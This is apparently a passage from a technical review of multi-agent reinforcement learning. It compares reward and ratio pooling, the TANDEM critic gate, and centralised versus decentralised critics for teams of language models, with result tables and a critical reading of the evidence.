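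The bias can determine whether a team does well or badly. In one test, 20 agents formed a ring in which the most tempting action harmed the next two agents but not the agent that took it. Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended with a team return of −159. When they also counted their nearest neighbours' rewards, the return was 158. In three other games, where agents suffered at least part of the harm from their own actions, adding other agents' rewards made little difference.

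Learning from too many rewards can be just as harmful. In a simulated road network with 196 traffic lights, with three training runs per method, lights that learned from their own rewards, or from those of neighbours up to two junctions away, ended with average queues of 6.5 to 6.8. Lights that learned from all 196 rewards barely improved during training and ended with average queues of 15.6 and average waiting times more than three times as long. If the rewards were independent and had equal variance, the sum of all 196 would have 39 times the variance of the sum over one light and its four neighbours.

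Zhao and Li conclude that the best set contains exactly the agents whose rewards depend on agent $i$'s action. Their proof does not quite establish this, because leaving out a neighbour that is only slightly affected could reduce the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. A firm that cares only about its own profit has no bias to correct, because that profit is its reward.

Some methods pool information in a second way, by multiplying the ratios $w_j$ of several agents in PPO's objective. If agent $i$'s objective contains agent $m$'s ratio, agent $m$'s policy also learns from agent $i$'s reward. Zhao and Li prove that at the start of an update, pooling ratios has the same expected gradient as pooling the corresponding rewards. Once the policies have moved, however, the variance of the product is

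$$\prod_j \left(1 + \mathrm{Var}(w_j)\right) - 1.$$

If each ratio has a variance of 0.01, the product for 196 agents has a variance of about 6. In the road network, using the product of all 196 ratios prevented learning even when each traffic light was trained only on nearby rewards.

Pooling ratios also requires more access than pooling rewards. The ratio $w_j$ depends on agent $j$'s old and new action probabilities, which come from its policy (level 1 on the four-level scale). To pool rewards, each neighbour only has to report one number per step.

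### When the critic knows more than the actors

A centralised critic may assess actions using facts that the actors will never see. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, argue that this makes policies depend on information they lack after training. Their method uses one critic network twice at every step. The first pass takes the full state and produces a centralised advantage $\hat{A}^G_i$. The second hides everything agent $i$ cannot observe and produces a decentralised advantage $\hat{A}^W_i$. A gate then mixes the two:

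$$\chi_i = \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\, -\hat{A}^G_i \hat{A}^W_i)}{m}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \chi_i \hat{A}^G_i + (1 - \chi_i)\hat{A}^W_i.$$

Here $m$ measures how much the product of the two advantages varies across the batch. If both advantages have the same sign, the gate is 0 and the policy learns only from the decentralised one. If the signs differ, the gate is positive and the policy also learns from the centralised one. For example, with $\hat{A}^G_i = -2$, $\hat{A}^W_i = 1$ and $m = 2$, the gate is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the mixed advantage is −1.28, so the update discourages an action that the decentralised advantage alone would have encouraged.

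Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested TANDEM on three kinds of task. In discovery, robots with short-range sensors search for targets. In sampling, they collect readings with noisy sensors. In the wildfire task, firefighters come and go while fires start and spread. TANDEM had the highest average return in eight of nine set-ups, compared with six methods that all use centralised training. Two of its variants are more informative, because they use the same network with only one of the two advantages:

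| Average return | Centralised advantage only | Decentralised advantage only | TANDEM | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, small | 4.12 | 3.81 | 3.70 | 2.63 |
| Discovery, larger | 9.10 | 7.14 | 6.91 | 5.48 |
| Sampling, less noise | 40.21 | 40.32 | 38.87 | 37.42 |
| Sampling, more noise | 36.92 | 36.71 | 37.79 | 31.68 |
| Wildfire, open | 288.0 | 272.6 | 290.1 | 251.5 |
| Wildfire, more open | 298.0 | 309.8 | 306.6 | 315.3 |

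The centralised advantage alone did best in the discovery tasks, where the hidden information made the largest difference to the critic's predictions, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for TANDEM. Compared with using the decentralised advantage alone, the gate clearly helped only in the first wildfire task. Both variants beat MAPPO in five of the six set-ups, so most of TANDEM's lead probably comes from its different critic network.

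Each figure comes from a single training run. The significance tests compare 100 games played by the trained policies, so they do not show whether another run would produce the same ranking. The decentralised variant also learned its values from targets computed with the full state, and the paper reports no results for a fully independent learner. TANDEM needs extra computation in training too, because with $n$ agents it evaluates the critic on $1+n$ versions of the state at every step.

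### Teams of language models

For language models, an action can be a whole response, and the history is the conversation so far. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The two models write their responses in parallel and receive a common reward. One version uses a centralised critic that receives both conversations, while the other gives each model its own critic, which receives only that model's conversation. A third method, MAGRPO, has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

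| Task | Turns | Score measures | MAGRPO | Decentralised critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 1 | Writing quality | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts | 1 | Writing quality | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Writing code | 2 | Tests passed | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building letters in Minecraft | 4 | Match with the plan | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house in Minecraft | 4 | Match with the plan | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

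Decentralised critics were good enough for one-turn writing tasks, in which small improvements in the text bring small improvements in reward. They did much worse at coding, where a single wrong token can make a program fail. Models trained with them scored 59.1%, below the 62.5% that the same models reached without training when one saw the other's code before writing its own. In the house-building task, the house matched the plan about equally well with either kind of critic. However, the agents also had to fight off spiders, and they kept 86.4% of their health with the centralised critic but only 43.8% with decentralised ones.

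Liu and colleagues attribute the unstable training in the coding task to sparse rewards, and the failures in Minecraft to non-stationarity that builds up over the four turns. These results are compatible with the proof that centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, because the proof assumes accurate critics and the decentralised ones did not converge. The test conditions were slightly favourable to the decentralised critics, which received the turn number and a measure of the team's progress, information that such critics would often lack.

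The slides for *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* summarise the pattern as an advantage for centralised critics in tasks with long horizons or sparse rewards. The evidence for each factor separately is thin because the tasks also differ in subject and in the models used, no experiment changes only the length or only the reward, and the longest task has only four turns.

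Training without a critic avoids the problem of inaccurate values but requires more responses. If $n$ models each try $K$ responses at every point of a conversation with $H$ turns, and the conversation continues from each attempt, the number of responses is

$$nK\,\frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1}.$$

Two models with four attempts per turn must generate 40 responses for a two-turn task and 680 for a four-turn task. With one attempt per turn, as in actor-critic training, they generate four and eight responses. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the number of attempts per turn to two in Minecraft. In the coding task, MAGRPO took about 5,000 steps to reach stable results, and the centralised critic took about 2,000. MAGRPO also needs a task that the designer can restart from the same point, which rules out most live dealings with a customer or competitor.

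*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) combines a centralised critic with a recurrent network that summarises what an agent knows, including messages from its partner. Both the agent's language model and the critic use this summary. During training, the network also learns to predict the partner's action and hidden facts about the task. The correct answers come from the completed episode and the environment's internal state, so the designer needs full records for training, but the agents don't need them afterwards.

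| Success or answer score, % | Single trained agent | Centralised critic | With partner prediction | With task prediction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Combining several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
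| Operating a phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Editing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Predicting facts about the task helped more than predicting the partner's action in every task except bridge building, where the agents had to divide up the construction. Chen and colleagues did not test the summary network without any predictions, so some of the gain may come from the summary itself. The test sets are small, with three maps for bridge building.

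Splitting a task between agents can make it harder. In the file task, one agent could read files but not change them, and the other could change them but not read them. The two agents had to pass on every file's location in a message, and without predictions they did worse than a single agent that did both jobs.

### Collecting the data

A centralised critic needs data from every agent in one place. With $N$ agents, a critic that takes all their observations has an input $N$ times as long as one agent's, and if every agent has its own such critic, the total input length grows with $N^2$. The problem is greater for language models because their observations are long texts. Chen and colleagues' critic receives the agents' summaries instead of their full conversations. This keeps its input short, but the summaries may leave out something important.

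Decentralised training may still need a simulator. The StarCraft agents trained for up to 10 million steps with either kind of critic. A firm that sets one price a day would need more than 27,000 years to collect that much experience. It could learn a simpler task with far less data, but it would still lose profit on every bad price it tried. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that safety and efficiency are common reasons to train in a laboratory or simulation, where information about all the agents is often available anyway.

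Privacy depends on when the agents share their data. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) recommends training with a centralised critic that reads full transcripts, tool logs and unfinished work, then giving each agent only a limited extract. This respects access controls after training, but whoever runs the training has already seen all the data. Two companies that want their agents to cooperate without showing each other their documents would need separate critics or a third party that both trust with the transcripts.

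With separate critics, each company must work out which of its agent's actions contributed to a joint result. According to *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods that train language models independently need carefully designed rewards for each agent or role. By training independently, the companies could avoid sharing transcripts, but they would have to agree on what counts as a good contribution from each side.
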